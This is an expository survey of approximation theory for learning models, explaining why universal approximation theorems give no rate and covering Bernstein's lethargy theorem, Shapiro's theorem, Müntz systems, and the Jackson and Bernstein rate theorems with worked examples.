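# Approximation Rates in Learning Theory: Why Universal Approximation Is Not Enough

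## What does a universal approximation theorem prove?

Approximation theory is the branch of mathematical analysis that studies how closely simple, easily computed functions can match complicated ones. It grew out of nineteenth-century work on polynomials and Fourier series and is now also used in machine learning. A trained model is a computable function that approximates a relationship nobody can write down, such as the one between the pixels of a photograph and the name of the animal in it. Approximation theory addresses whether a family of models contains a good one, which must be true before training can find one.

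Universal approximation theorems prove that many model families can approximate any function in a given class to any desired accuracy, if the model can be as large as needed. An approximation rate is more informative because it tells us how fast the best possible error falls as the allowed model size grows.

### Targets, models and error

*A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) states the problem in general terms. The *target* f is the function, or input-output relationship, that we want to reproduce. A *target class* is a set of targets that share a property, such as all continuous functions on the unit square or all those whose slope never exceeds 1. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of all functions that a type of model can represent with no limit on its size. The *budget* m caps the size, and Hₘ is the set of functions in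 H that a model within this budget can represent. These sets are nested, since a larger model can represent whatever a smaller one can, and their union is H. For polynomials in one variable, m could be the number of coefficients.

Comparing a target with a model requires a distance between functions, and two are common. The *uniform norm* gives the largest gap between f and g anywhere on the domain. The *mean-square norm* gives the square root of the average squared gap over the inputs. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, links the first to applications where a network must do well on every input at once, and the second to those where average performance matters. The two distances can differ greatly. For example, a function that equals 1 on an interval of length one millionth and 0 on the rest of [0, 1] is at distance 1 from the zero function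 in the uniform norm, but 0.001 in the mean-square norm.

The *best approximation error* is then

Eₘ(f) = inf ‖f − g‖, over all g in Hₘ,

where "inf" means the smallest distance, or the value that the distances approach if no single model attains it. Because the sets are nested, Eₘ(f) can never rise as m grows. Data and training do not enter into it: it is the error of the best model of that size, whether or not anyone could find it. The hypothesis class is *dense* in the target class, or *universal*, if Eₘ(f) tends to zero for every target f.

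In that definition, we first fix a target and a precision ε, then choose an m large enough to bring the error below ε. *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks* (2018) states the network version in this order. The order matters because a different target or a smaller ε may require a different m, and the definition sets no upper bound on m.

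### Feedforward networks

A feedforward neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit, or *neuron*, multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds a constant (the bias, or threshold), and applies a fixed function σ, the *activation*. Layers between the input and the output are *hidden* layers. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, use *width* for the number of neurons in a hidden layer and *depth* for the number of hidden layers. With one hidden layer of m neurons and a single output, the network computes

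a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ),

where x is the vector of d inputs, each wⱼ is a vector of d weights, and the aⱼ and bⱼ are numbers. The older literature favours *sigmoidal* activations, which tend to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right; the standard example is 1/(1 + e^(-z)). The most common choice in practice is the rectified linear unit or *ReLU*, max{0, z}, which is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

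The number of parameters depends on the shape of the network. By the formula in DeVore and colleagues' survey, a fully connected network with 10 inputs, one output and a single hidden layer of width 100 has 1,201 parameters, while one with three hidden layers of that width has 21,401. The size of a one-hidden-layer network is usually measured by its number of neurons, m.

### The classical theorems

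Karl Weierstrass proved the first significant density theorems in 1885. For every continuous function f on a closed interval and every ε > 0, there is a polynomial within ε of f throughout the interval. Pinkus (2005) recounts in *Density in Approximation Theory* that Weierstrass had earlier presented a continuous function with no derivative at any point. Polynomials can approximate even that function, although they have derivatives of every order.

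Henri Lebesgue's 1898 proof of Weierstrass's theorem begins by approximating a continuous function on an interval with a polygonal line, which can be made as close as one wishes. Every polygonal line is a combination of shifted copies of |x|, so Lebesgue only needed to approximate |x| by polynomials, which he did with an explicit series. The first step is itself a density theorem for continuous piecewise-linear functions, the simplest *splines*. Polynomials in several variables are also dense on any closed and bounded set. *Density Methods and Results in Approximation Theory* (Pinkus, 2004) derives this in a few lines from Marshall Stone's generalisation of Weierstrass's theorem.

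The corresponding theorems for networks followed about a century later. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that networks with one hidden layer and any continuous sigmoidal activation are dense, in the uniform norm, in the continuous functions on the unit cube [0, 1]^d. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar result for "squashing" activations, which are nondecreasing sigmoidal functions. Two years later Hornik showed that the activation need not be sigmoidal. Any continuous, bounded and nonconstant activation gives density in the uniform norm on closed and bounded sets, and for the mean-square norm the activation need not be continuous. Hornik concluded that networks are universal because of their architecture, not the particular activation.

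That leaves out the ReLU, which is unbounded. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) proves that, for activations with at most mild discontinuities, one-hidden-layer networks are dense in the continuous functions if and only if the activation is not a polynomial.

One direction is immediate. If σ is a polynomial of degree k, then every network built from it is a polynomial of degree at most k, however many neurons it has. The other direction leads back to Weierstrass. Suppose that σ is smooth and there is one input. The quotient

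[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)] / h

is a network with two neurons. As h shrinks it converges to the derivative with respect to w, which is xσ′(wx + b), and at w = 0 this is a constant multiple of x. Repeating the operation k times yields a multiple of x^k, and since σ is not a polynomial one can always pick b so that the multiple is not zero. Networks can therefore come arbitrarily close to every power of x, hence to every polynomial, hence to every continuous function. Leshno and colleagues handle rougher activations by smoothing them first. They pass from one input to many with *ridge functions*, functions that depend on the inputs only through a single weighted sum; finite sums of these are dense in any number of variables. The output weights in the quotient above are 1/h and −1/h, so this particular route to accuracy runs through weights that grow without limit.

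### Cybenko's proof

Cybenko's five-step proof by contradiction uses a criterion that Frigyes Riesz had found by 1911. The criterion applies to a *linear subspace*, a set S of functions that contains all sums and multiples of its members. A *linear functional* assigns a number to each function in a way that respects sums and multiples. S is dense exactly when the zero functional is the only continuous linear functional that equals zero on every function in S.

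1. Let S be the set of all one-hidden-layer networks with activation σ, of every finite width. Suppose that S is not dense in the continuous functions on the cube.
2. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is then a nonzero continuous linear functional that vanishes on every network in S.
3. By the Riesz representation theorem, this functional is integration against some signed measure μ, a distribution of positive and negative mass over the cube. A single neuron is itself a network, so the integral of σ(w·x + b) against μ is zero for every w and b.
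4. Multiply w and b by an ever larger factor. The sigmoidal neuron steepens into a step, equal to 1 on one side of a hyperplane and 0 on the other. In the limit μ must give zero mass to every half-space.
5. Sums of such steps can build any staircase function of w·x, and staircases approximate sines and cosines. So the Fourier transform of μ is zero everywhere, which forces μ itself to be zero. That contradicts step 2.

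None of these steps involves a neuron count, and a more careful write-up could not add one, because the criterion requires S to be a linear subspace. Networks of one fixed width do not form a subspace, since the sum of two networks with m neurons each generally needs 2m neurons. DeVore and colleagues make the same point about fixed architectures in general. Cybenko therefore has to pool the networks of all widths before applying the criterion. The proof also works by contradiction, so it shows that a good network exists without constructing one.

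*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) gives an elementary argument for a single input that covers far fewer target functions than Cybenko's but shows how many neurons are enough for a given error. Suppose f is a function on [0, 1] whose slope never exceeds C in size, and the activation is a step from 0 to 1. The argument divides the interval into m equal pieces and places one neuron at the left end of each, so that the network's output jumps there to the current value of f. Between jumps f can change by at most C/m, so the error is at most C/m. With C = 1, 100 neurons guarantee an error of at most 0.01.

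### What density does establish

Density guarantees that no target has an *error floor*, a positive number below which the error never falls, whatever the budget. If a class is not dense, at least one target has such a floor. For example, networks of any size with one input and the activation z² can compute only polynomials of degree at most two, and three neurons are enough to compute all of them. The best such approximation to |x| on [−1, 1] is x² + 1/8, which has a maximum error of 1/8, so adding more neurons cannot reduce the error any further.

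Leshno and colleagues give another example. The sine is bounded, continuous and not a polynomial, but without biases every network that uses it as the activation function is an odd function, so its output at 0 is 0. The cosine equals 1 at 0, so no such network can approximate it with an error below 1, however large the network is. Adding biases removes this limit because a shifted sine is a cosine.

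Limiting a network's size or weights can also keep its error above a positive minimum. With a continuous activation and two or more inputs, one-hidden-layer networks of any fixed width are never dense, so their width must grow to approximate every continuous function arbitrarily well. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) traces this classical result to the theory of ridge functions. Cybenko also allowed weights of any size, which can matter. *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (2026) studies ReLU networks of fixed depth under constraints that the version titled *Neural Networks With Dense Weights Are Not Universal Approximators* describes as modeling a notion of dense connectivity. When the number of inputs is large enough, some target function with bounded slope is more than 1/16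 away from every such network.

In classification, the target jumps from one label to another, so a continuous network cannot approximate it uniformly to arbitrary accuracy. Cybenko proved instead that for any such decision function, some network matches it closely except on a set of inputs whose total volume can be made as small as desired.

### What density leaves out

In the closing section of his paper, Cybenko acknowledges that the theorem deals only with existence. He asks how many terms an approximation of given quality needs, and strongly suspects that most problems "will require astronomical numbers of terms". He suspects this because of the *curse of dimensionality*, the exponential growth of the required number of terms with the number of inputs. For example, if one divides the unit cube into cells of side 1/10 and assigns a neuron to each, one input requires 10 neurons and ten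 inputs require 10 billion. According to *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Cybenko's theorem leaves open both the number of neurons and how to find good parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the theorem does not give the parameters' numerical values.

Density also gives no reason to prefer one type of model over another. Polynomials, splines and one-hidden-layer networks are all dense in the continuous functions on the cube, and similar theorems exist for many other architectures, including transformers. DeVore and colleagues conclude that universality "cannot be the main reason why neural networks are so effective in practice", since every family commonly used for numerical approximation has it.

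They can differ in how fast Eₘ(f) falls. Jiang and colleagues sort the results of approximation theory into three types. A *density* theorem establishes that the error tends to zero for every target in the class. A *Jackson-type*, or direct, theorem starts from a property of the target, such as a bound on its derivatives, and derives a minimum speed at which the error must fall. A *Bernstein-type*, or inverse, theorem starts from the speed at which the error falls and derives a property that the target must have.

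How much the speed matters is a question of arithmetic. Suppose that the error is exactly m^(-p) for some exponent p > 0. An error of ε then requires a budget of

m = (1/ε)^(1/p).

| Exponent p | Budget for error 0.1 | Budget for error 0.01 | Growth in budget that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10 | × 1.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | × 2 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 10,000 | × 4 |
| 1/10 | 10^10 | 10^20 | × 1,024 |

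All four rows are compatible with density, so a universal approximation theorem applies equally to all of them, even though a model with 10 terms can be written on one line and nobody will build one with 10^20 neurons. Convergence can be even slower than in the last row, since a dense class can contain targets whose error falls more slowly than any power of m.

A rate also includes a constant, C·m^(-p), where C depends on the target and measures how hard it is for the class to approximate. The required budget becomes (C/ε)^(1/p), so a small exponent magnifies the effect of the constant. Doubling C multiplies the budget by about 1.4 when p = 2 and by 1,024 when p = 1/10. Constants can also reverse a ranking at small sizes. If one class has error 1,000·m^(-2) on some target and another has m^(-1/2), the second has the smaller error for every budget below 100. Both errors are 0.1 at a budget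 of 100, and at 10,000 the first class has error 0.00001 and the second 0.01.

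## How slowly can the error fall in a dense class?

Density does not guarantee any rate. For any sequence of positive numbers ε₀ ≥ ε₁ ≥ ε₂ ≥ … that tends to zero, however slowly, some target has an error of at least εₙ at every budget n. This holds for polynomials and for most other dense classes in common use. Sergei Bernstein proved the polynomial case, called the *lethargy theorem*, in 1938.

### A target with any error sequence

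In the mean-square norm the proof takes a few lines. Let e₁, e₂, e₃, … be *orthonormal* functions: each has norm 1, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. The constant 1 and suitably scaled cosines of increasing frequency are an example on [0, 1]. A model with budget n is any combination of the first n of them, and we suppose that all such combinations together are dense. Now define the target

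f = √(ε₀² − ε₁²) e₁ + √(ε₁² − ε₂²) e₂ + √(ε₂² − ε₃²) e₃ + …

For orthonormal functions, the squared norm of a sum is the sum of the squared coefficients. The best model with n terms therefore copies the first n terms of f and omits the rest, which leaves a squared error of

(εₙ² − εₙ₊₁²) + (εₙ₊₁² − εₙ₊₂²) + … = εₙ².

Everything after the first εₙ² cancels, so the error after n terms is exactly εₙ.

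Let εₙ = 1/ln(n + e), where e = 2.718…, so that the sequence starts at 1. Reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 22,000 terms, and reaching 0.01 takes about 10^43. Halving the error roughly squares the number of terms needed. Adding a second logarithm gives an even slower sequence that is just as easy to write down, 1/ln ln(n + e^e), for which the number of terms needed to reach an error of 0.1 has 9,566 digits.

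No such formula is available in the uniform norm, but Bernstein's theorem is equally exact there. As Aksoy (2018), in *Extensions of Bernstein's Lethargy Theorem*, states it, for every non-increasing sequence of positive numbers that tends to zero there is a continuous function on [0, 1] whose best approximation by polynomials of degree at most n has exactly the nth number as its error. Aksoy, Al-Ansari and colleagues (2016), in *Subspace Condition for Bernstein's Lethargy Theorem*, credit A. F. Timan with the extension to any strictly nested finite-dimensional subspaces Y₁ ⊂ Y₂ ⊂ …. One can build the target from the largest subspace downwards:

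1. Fix N. Take a function outside Y_N and scale it so that its distance from Y_N is ε_N.
2. Subtract its best approximation in Y_N. The remainder has norm ε_N, so its distance from the smaller space Y_(N−1) is at most ε_N, which is no more than ε_(N−1).
3. Add a growing multiple of some function that lies in Y_N but not in Y_(N−1). The distance from Y_N stays the same, while the distance from Y_(N−1) changes continuously and grows without limit. At some point it equals ε_(N−1).
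4. Repeat down to Y₁. The result is a function f_N with the prescribed error at each of the first N budgets.
5. Let N grow. For each n, all the later f_N lie within εₙ of a bounded part of the finite-dimensional space Yₙ. Since εₙ tends to zero, compactness gives a convergent subsequence, and its limit has the prescribed error at every budget.

*On a Theorem of Nikol'skii* (Aksoy and Peng, 2025) presents the downward construction, which V. N. Nikol'skii published in 1963 for finitely many prescribed errors. The compactness step fails if the subspaces are infinite-dimensional. For such subspaces, the only infinite-dimensional spaces known to allow every error sequence exactly are Hilbert spaces, such as the one in the mean-square example. S. V. Konyagin proved in 2013 that in a general Banach space, some target has errors between εₙ and 8εₙ.

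Because the errors can be prescribed exactly, extrapolating from measured errors can be misleading. Some continuous function has polynomial approximation error exactly 1/n for each degree n from 1 to 1000, and its error then stays at 0.001 for the next 10^40 degrees.

### One target or all targets at once

Density lets the required budget depend on the target. Suppose we instead fix the budget and look for the worst target in the *unit ball*, the set of continuous functions with values between −1 and 1.

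For polynomials of degree below n on [−1, 1], a worst target is the Chebyshev polynomial Tₙ(x) = cos(n arccos x), which has degree n. It alternates between 1 and −1 at n + 1 points. Any polynomial closer than 1 to Tₙ would have the same sign as Tₙ at all those points, so it would have at least n zeros. A nonzero polynomial of degree below n has fewer than n zeros, so the best approximation to Tₙ is the zero function, with error 1, although allowing degree n would reduce the error to zero.

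The same happens with any finite-dimensional linear class. If we take a continuous function outside the class, subtract its best approximation, and scale the remainder to norm 1, the result is at distance 1 from the class. No function in the unit ball is farther away, because the class contains the zero function. The worst error over the unit ball is therefore 1 however many terms we use, even though the error for each individual target tends to zero as the number of terms grows.

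So far each budget has its own bad target. In 1964 Harold Shapiro found a general way to show that a single target is bad for the whole sequence. Suppose, to the contrary, that every f satisfied Eₙ(f) ≤ C·εₙ for all n, with a constant C that may depend on f. For each positive integer k, the targets for which C = k is large enough form a closed set. These countably many sets cover the whole space, so by the Baire category theorem at least one of them contains a ball. Averaging that ball with its mirror image gives a ball around zero, and rescaling then gives one constant C′ with Eₙ(f) ≤ C′·εₙ for every f in the unit ball. Since εₙ tends to zero, the worst error over the unit ball would also tend to zero, but it is 1 for every n.

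Shapiro's theorem therefore rules out both a uniform guarantee and a rate that holds for every continuous function with a constant that depends on the function. I. S. Tyuriemskih strengthened the conclusion in 1967 to Eₙ(f) ≥ εₙ for every n.

### Nonlinear classes and networks

Networks with n neurons do not form a linear space, so none of this applies to them directly. In *Approximation Schemes Satisfying Shapiro's Theorem*, Almira and Oikhberg (2010) use weaker conditions. The sets of models must be nested and have a dense union, multiplying a model by a constant must not increase its size, and the sum of two models of size n must fit within some larger size K(n). For networks with one hidden layer, K(n) = 2n.

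They show that arbitrarily slow targets exist if and only if the worst error over the unit ball is exactly 1 at every budget. A smaller value rules them out because the error could then be reduced repeatedly. If n neurons could always bring it down to 0.9 times the target's norm, a second network of n neurons could approximate what the first left over and bring the error to 0.81 times the norm, and k such networks together would bring it to 0.9^k times the norm. When the budget of a sum of networks is the sum of their budgets, as it is here, a class either has arbitrarily slow targets or approximates every target exponentially fast, so a rate such as 1/n for all continuous functions is impossible.

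In some schemes, the error cannot fall arbitrarily slowly. Almira and Oikhberg consider functions on (0, 1) that take at most m different values. Rounding approximates every function with values between −1 and 1 to within 1/m, so ten values suffice for an error of 0.1. This is possible because m limits only the number of values, while the sets on which the model takes them may be arbitrarily complicated.

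The error in a class can fall arbitrarily slowly if, for infinitely many n, there is a target whose error shrinks by no more than a fixed factor when the budget grows from n to K(n). *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks*, by Almira, Lopez-de-Teruel, Romero-López and Voigtlaender, applies this test to networks with at least two inputs, one hidden layer and any continuous activation. It shows that for every sequence εₙ that tends to zero, some continuous target has an error of at least εₙ with n neurons, for all n.

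Each neuron is a ridge function, so a network with n neurons is a sum of n ridge functions. The proof considers all such sums, a larger class than the networks themselves. V. E. Maiorov had shown that, over targets with suitably bounded first derivatives, the worst error of these sums lies between two constant multiples of n^(−1/(d−1)), where d is the number of inputs. So if a target's error with 2n ridge functions is nearly the worst possible, its error with n is at most a constant multiple of that, as the test requires. Because the proof allows any ridge functions, it gives a single target whose error falls slowly for every continuous activation, even if each neuron uses a different one.

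The result for deep networks assumes that the activation is either a continuous piecewise polynomial with finitely many pieces, such as the ReLU, or a rational function without poles. Here one input variable is enough. For any fixed schedule of growing depths and widths, such as 10^k layers of width 10^k at stage k, some continuous target has an error of at least ε_k at every stage k. Along a straight line through the input space, a ReLU network is a piecewise-linear function with a limited number of pieces, and such functions pass the test. The proof takes a target whose error falls slowly on the line and extends it to the rest of the input space by keeping it constant in the perpendicular directions.

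The restrictions on inputs and activations are necessary. Some specially constructed activations allow a network of fixed size to reach any desired accuracy, either with one input and one hidden layer or with any number of inputs and several hidden layers.

### All powers and prime powers

An ordinary target can also be slow to approximate if the class suits it badly. We can compare two families on [0, 1]: all the powers 1, x, x², x³, …, and the constant 1 with only the powers that have prime exponents, x², x³, x⁵, x⁷, …. By Müntz's theorem of 1914, in the form Pinkus gives, if the exponents 0 = λ₀ < λ₁ < … tend to infinity, linear combinations of the powers are dense in the continuous functions on [0, 1] if and only if the sum of 1/λₖ over k ≥ 1 is infinite. The reciprocals of the primes have an infinite sum, so both families are dense. Using only perfect squares as the nonzero exponents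 would not give a dense family, because their reciprocals sum to π²/6.

Now take the target f(x) = x. The full family contains it. For the prime family, Müntz's proof provides an exact formula for the best mean-square error, which for this target is

(1/√3) × the product of |λₖ − 1|/(λₖ + 2) over all the exponents used.

Each prime p contributes a factor of 1 − 3/(p + 2), so the product shrinks roughly like e^(−3s), where s is the sum of the reciprocals of the primes used. Density requires only that s grow without limit, but the error falls slowly if s grows slowly. The sum of 1/k over whole numbers k up to N grows like ln N, while the sum of 1/p over primes p up to P grows only like ln ln P. For all primes up to 10^24, that sum is about 4.3.

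Mertens's estimates for products over primes give a mean-square error of about 0.18/(ln P)³ for f(x) = x, where P is the largest exponent. Reducing this error to 0.0001 takes roughly 17,000 terms, and reducing it to 0.000001 takes about 5 × 10^22. The uniform error is never smaller than the mean-square error, so reducing it to the same level takes at least as many terms.

An upper bound comes from the Müntz–Jackson theorem. *Stability in the inverse Steklov problem on warped product Riemannian manifolds* (2018), a paper on an inverse problem in geometry, quotes it in a convenient form. If f has a continuous derivative f′, and consecutive exponents, starting from 0, differ by at least 2, then the uniform error is at most

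20 × max|f′| × the product of (λₖ − 1)/(λₖ + 1) over the nonzero exponents.

The exponents 2 and 3 are too close together, so we leave out x². That is harmless, because a bound for the smaller family also holds for the larger one. With the odd exponents 3, 5, …, 2n + 1 the product collapses to 1/(n + 1). With the odd primes up to P it is about 1.56/(ln P)². For a continuously differentiable target whose slope never exceeds 1, this gives:

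| Exponents besides 0 | Bound on the uniform error | Terms that guarantee 0.1 | Terms that guarantee 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7, …, 2n + 1 | 20/(n + 1) | 200 | 2,000 |
| Odd primes up to P | about 31/(ln P)² | about 2.8 million | about 3 × 10^22 |

Polynomials that use all powers up to x^(2n+1) do at least as well as the first row. Each entry is a sufficient number of terms, and a particular target may need far fewer. But the example f(x) = x shows that no power of the number of terms can replace the logarithm in the second row.

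### Are slow targets contrived?

Even simple functions that nobody designed to be slow can be slow to approximate. The target f(x) = x in the prime powers example is one. Another is f(x) = 1/ln(e/x), with f(0) = 0, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 on [0, 1]. When we approximate it by functions that are constant on each of m equal pieces of the interval, the steep first piece determines the error, which is 1/(2(1 + ln m)). An error of 0.1 therefore takes 55 pieces, and an error of 0.01 takes about 2 × 10^21. If the breakpoints can go anywhere, 5 and 50 pieces are enough. The rate depends on both the target and the class, so a slow rate may not be apparent from the target's formula.

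How typical slow targets are depends on what "typical" means. Shapiro's argument shows that, for any fixed sequence εₙ, the targets whose error is at most a constant times εₙ form a *meagre* set, a countable union of nowhere dense sets. In this topological sense, the error falls more slowly than εₙ for almost every continuous function. Almira and Oikhberg give an algebraic version for schemes that have slow targets and satisfy K(n) ≤ Cn for some constant C. In these schemes, the targets with a given power rate form a subspace of infinite codimension, so the subspace and finitely many extra functions can never span the whole space together.

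A probabilistic analysis can lead to the opposite conclusion. Brownian motion is the standard model of a continuous random path. With probability one, polynomials of degree n can approximate its path on [0, 1] with an error of at most C·n^(−0.49), where C depends on the path. These paths all lie in a meagre set. More generally, given any probability distribution over continuous functions, the error tends to zero for each function, so Egorov's theorem provides a single sequence that tends to zero and bounds the errors for 99% of the targets. This sequence depends on the distribution, and choosing a distribution is already an assumption about the targets.

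Despite this objection, no rate holds for all continuous functions, so any theorem that gives one must exclude some of them by assumption. Donald Newman's general version of the Müntz–Jackson theorem shows where the assumption enters. It covers every continuous f and bounds the error by a constant times the largest change in f over a distance ε, where ε depends only on the exponents. Newman's constant was 368, and *An Improved Constant for the Muntz-Jackson Theorem* (Odogwu, 1989) reduced it to 66. If f is merely continuous, its largest change over a distance ε tends to zero with ε, but the speed depends on f and can be arbitrarily slow. If we also assume that the slope of f stays between −1 and 1, the change is at most ε, so the bound gives a rate.

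## What is an approximation rate, and how is one proved?

A theorem that gives a rate first restricts the target class and then bounds the error for every target in it. The bound is usually a product:

Eₘ(f) ≤ C(f) · φ(m).

The constant C(f) is the target's *complexity measure*. The factor φ(m), usually a power m^(-p), is the same for every target in the class and decreases to zero as m grows. For example, if f has slope at most L, C(f) is typically a multiple of L, so doubling L doubles the bound for every m but doesn't change the exponent p.

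Jiang and Li (2023), in *Approximation Rate of the Transformer Architecture for Sequence Modeling*, note that different hypothesis classes usually have different complexity measures. They also want the targets of finite complexity to be dense among all targets, so that requiring finite complexity does not exclude too much. This density does not give a rate for the excluded targets. If an excluded target f is within δ of a target g of finite complexity, then Eₘ(f) ≤ δ + C(g)·φ(m), but if the error for f falls more slowly than φ, C(g) must grow without limit as g approaches f.

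The exponent can depend on the norm. Take a step function on [0, 1] that jumps from 0 to 1 at an irrational point, and approximate it by functions that are constant on each of m equal cells. The jump always falls inside a cell, where no constant comes closer than 1/2 to both values, so the uniform error is 1/2 for every m. In the mean-square norm, only that cell contributes to the error, which is at most 1/(2√m). For f(x) = x, the norm affects only the constant factor, with a uniform error of 0.5/m and a mean-square error of about 0.29/m.

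### Constants on a grid

The earlier step-function argument for one input extends to any number of inputs. Let f be a function on the unit cube [0, 1]^d that is *Lipschitz* with constant L, meaning that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y, where |x − y| is the ordinary distance.

1. Divide each side of the cube into k equal parts. This gives m = k^d cells with sides of length 1/k = m^(-1/d).
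2. On each cell, let the model equal the value of f at the cell's centre.
3. Every point of a cell lies within half a diagonal of the centre, a distance of at most √d/(2k).
4. The error is therefore at most L√d/(2k) = (L√d/2) · m^(-1/d).

If m is not a dth power, using the largest grid with fewer than m cells at most doubles the bound. With L = 1, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 50 cells for one input, 5,041 for two and about 10^22 for ten.

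No other choice of constants on the same grid improves the bound. The function L(x₁ + … + x_d)/√d is Lipschitz with constant L and changes by L√d/k along the diagonal of each cell, so any constant has an error of at least L√d/(2k) somewhere in the cell. This function is linear and has derivatives of every order, so assuming more smoothness does not raise the exponent for piecewise constants. If f is only *Hölder continuous* with exponent a between 0 and 1, meaning that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|^a, the same four steps give the slower rate m^(-a/d).

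### Jackson's theorem

Trigonometric polynomials can take advantage of any number of derivatives. A trigonometric polynomial of degree n is a combination of 1, cos x, sin x, …, cos nx, sin nx. It has 2n + 1 coefficients, so a rate in n is also a rate in the number of coefficients, with the same exponent. The targets are functions with period 2π. Dunham Jackson proved in 1911 that if f has r derivatives and the rth never exceeds M in size, then in the uniform norm

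Eₙ(f) ≤ c_r · M / n^r,

where c_r depends only on r.

The proof smooths f with a *kernel* K, which is an even, nonnegative trigonometric polynomial of degree at most n. Its integral over one period is 1, and most of its mass lies near zero. For r = 1, Shah, Urschel and West, in *What is Jackson's Constant?*, need only a short calculation:

1. Let p(x) be the integral of f(x − t)K(t) over one period of t. Substituting s = x − t turns this into the integral of f(s)K(x − s). As a function of x, K(x − s) is a combination of sines and cosines of degree at most n, so p is one too.
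2. Since K integrates to 1, f(x) − p(x) is the integral of [f(x) − f(x − t)]K(t). Its size is at most M times the integral of |t|K(t).
3. Choose K so that this last integral, the average distance of K's mass from zero, is of order 1/n.

Jackson used a multiple of (sin(kt/2)/sin(t/2))⁴ with k about n/2. This kernel has height of order n at zero and decays like 1/(n³t⁴), which makes the average distance of order 1/n. Replacing the fourth power with a square gives the older Fejér kernel, which decays only like 1/(nt²) and has an average distance of order (ln n)/n.

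The same kernel also works for functions with two derivatives. Because K is even, we can pair t with −t, and the error becomes half the average of 2f(x) − f(x + t) − f(x − t). This difference is at most Mt², and the average of t² under Jackson's kernel is of order 1/n², so the error is at most of that order. Nonnegative kernels cannot achieve a faster rate. They multiply cos x by at most cos(π/(n + 2)), which leaves an error of at least about 4.9/n². For higher r, the book chapter *Approximation of Univariate Functions* replaces f(x − t) by a combination of f(x + t), f(x + 2t) and so on. The combination differs from f(x) by at most a constant times |t|^r, and a higher power of the sine quotient keeps the average of |t|^r at order n^(-r).

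The cosine is a trigonometric polynomial of degree 1, so its best approximation error is zero from n = 1 on. A construction proves an upper bound on the best error, but the best error may be far smaller than that bound. Another example is the Bernstein polynomial of degree m, which averages the values f(0), f(1/m), …, f(1) with binomial weights that depend on x. Kiselman (1999), in *Approximation by polynomials*, shows that its error is at most 1.25/√m for a function on [0, 1] with slope at most 1. The best polynomials have error of order 1/m, which *Approximating Lipschitz and continuous functions by polynomials* (2023) identifies as the correct order for Lipschitz functions. To approximate |x − 1/2| to within 0.01, the Bernstein polynomial needs a degree of about 1,600, while the best polynomial needs a degree of about 14.

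### Bernstein's converse

Jackson's theorem does not rule out fast rates for rough functions. Sergei Bernstein and Charles de la Vallée Poussin ruled them out in the early twentieth century. Suppose that Eₙ(f) ≤ c/n^(r+δ) for every n ≥ 1, where r is a whole number and δ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Then f has r continuous derivatives, and the rth is Hölder continuous with exponent δ.

The main ingredient is *Bernstein's inequality*: a trigonometric polynomial t of degree n satisfies

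max|t′| ≤ n · max|t|.

The function sin nx gives equality. A version with an extra constant factor is enough for the converse and can be proved by smoothing. There is a kernel V of degree below 2n, no longer nonnegative, for which smoothing leaves every trigonometric polynomial t of degree n unchanged. Differentiating the smoothing integral puts the derivative on V, so max|t′| is at most max|t| times the integral of |V′|. That integral is of order n because V has height of order n and width of order 1/n.

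Now let tₖ be the best approximation to f of degree 2^k.

1. Write f = t₀ + (t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₁) + …. The series converges to f because the error tends to zero.
2. Both tₖ and tₖ₊₁ are within c·2^(-k(r+δ)) of f, so they differ by at most twice that.
3. The difference has degree at most 2^(k+1). Applying Bernstein's inequality r times shows that its rth derivative is at most a constant times 2^(kr) · 2^(-k(r+δ)) = 2^(-kδ).
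4. These bounds form a convergent geometric series. The rth derivatives of the terms therefore have a continuous sum, which is the rth derivative of f.
5. To see how much this derivative changes over a distance h, split the series where 2^k is about 1/h. One more use of Bernstein's inequality shows that each earlier term changes by at most a constant times h·2^(k(1−δ)). Each later term changes by at most twice its size. Both groups add up to at most a constant times h^δ.

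The degrees must double for the argument to work. If the degree rose by one at a time, the bound on the derivative of the nth term would be of order n^(-δ), and the sum of these bounds would be infinite.

It also needs δ < 1. For δ = 1, each of the roughly log₂(1/h) earlier terms in step 5 can contribute a multiple of h, and the bound becomes h·ln(1/h). Jiang and colleagues gloss the converse as saying that Jackson's rate n^(-r) forces r continuous derivatives, but this is slightly too strong. The function

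cos x + cos(2x)/2 + cos(4x)/4 + cos(8x)/8 + …

has Eₙ(f) ≤ 2/n, since cutting off the series after degree n leaves at most that much. Yet G. H. Hardy proved in 1916 that it has no finite derivative at any point.

### Which functions have a given rate?

Together, the two theorems show that if s is not a whole number, the error is at most a constant times n^(-s) exactly when f has smoothness s. This smoothness means that f has k continuous derivatives, where k is the whole part of s, and that the kth derivative is Hölder continuous with exponent s − k. The direct half uses a refinement of Jackson's theorem that takes the fraction s − k into account. The equivalence also holds for whole numbers if we measure smoothness by higher differences. For s = 1, the condition is that |f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)| never exceeds a constant times |h|, and Hardy's function satisfies it.

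Either theorem alone would be much less informative. Jackson's theorem guarantees a rate of 1/n for |sin x| because its slope is at most 1, but it does not exclude a faster rate. Bernstein's theorem excludes a faster rate such as n^(-1.1), which would give |sin x| a continuous derivative, because the function has a kink at every multiple of π. But Bernstein's theorem alone would allow slow rates for many smooth functions. The limit on |sin x| applies to one target and one hypothesis class, and showing that no class with the same budget can do better requires other arguments.

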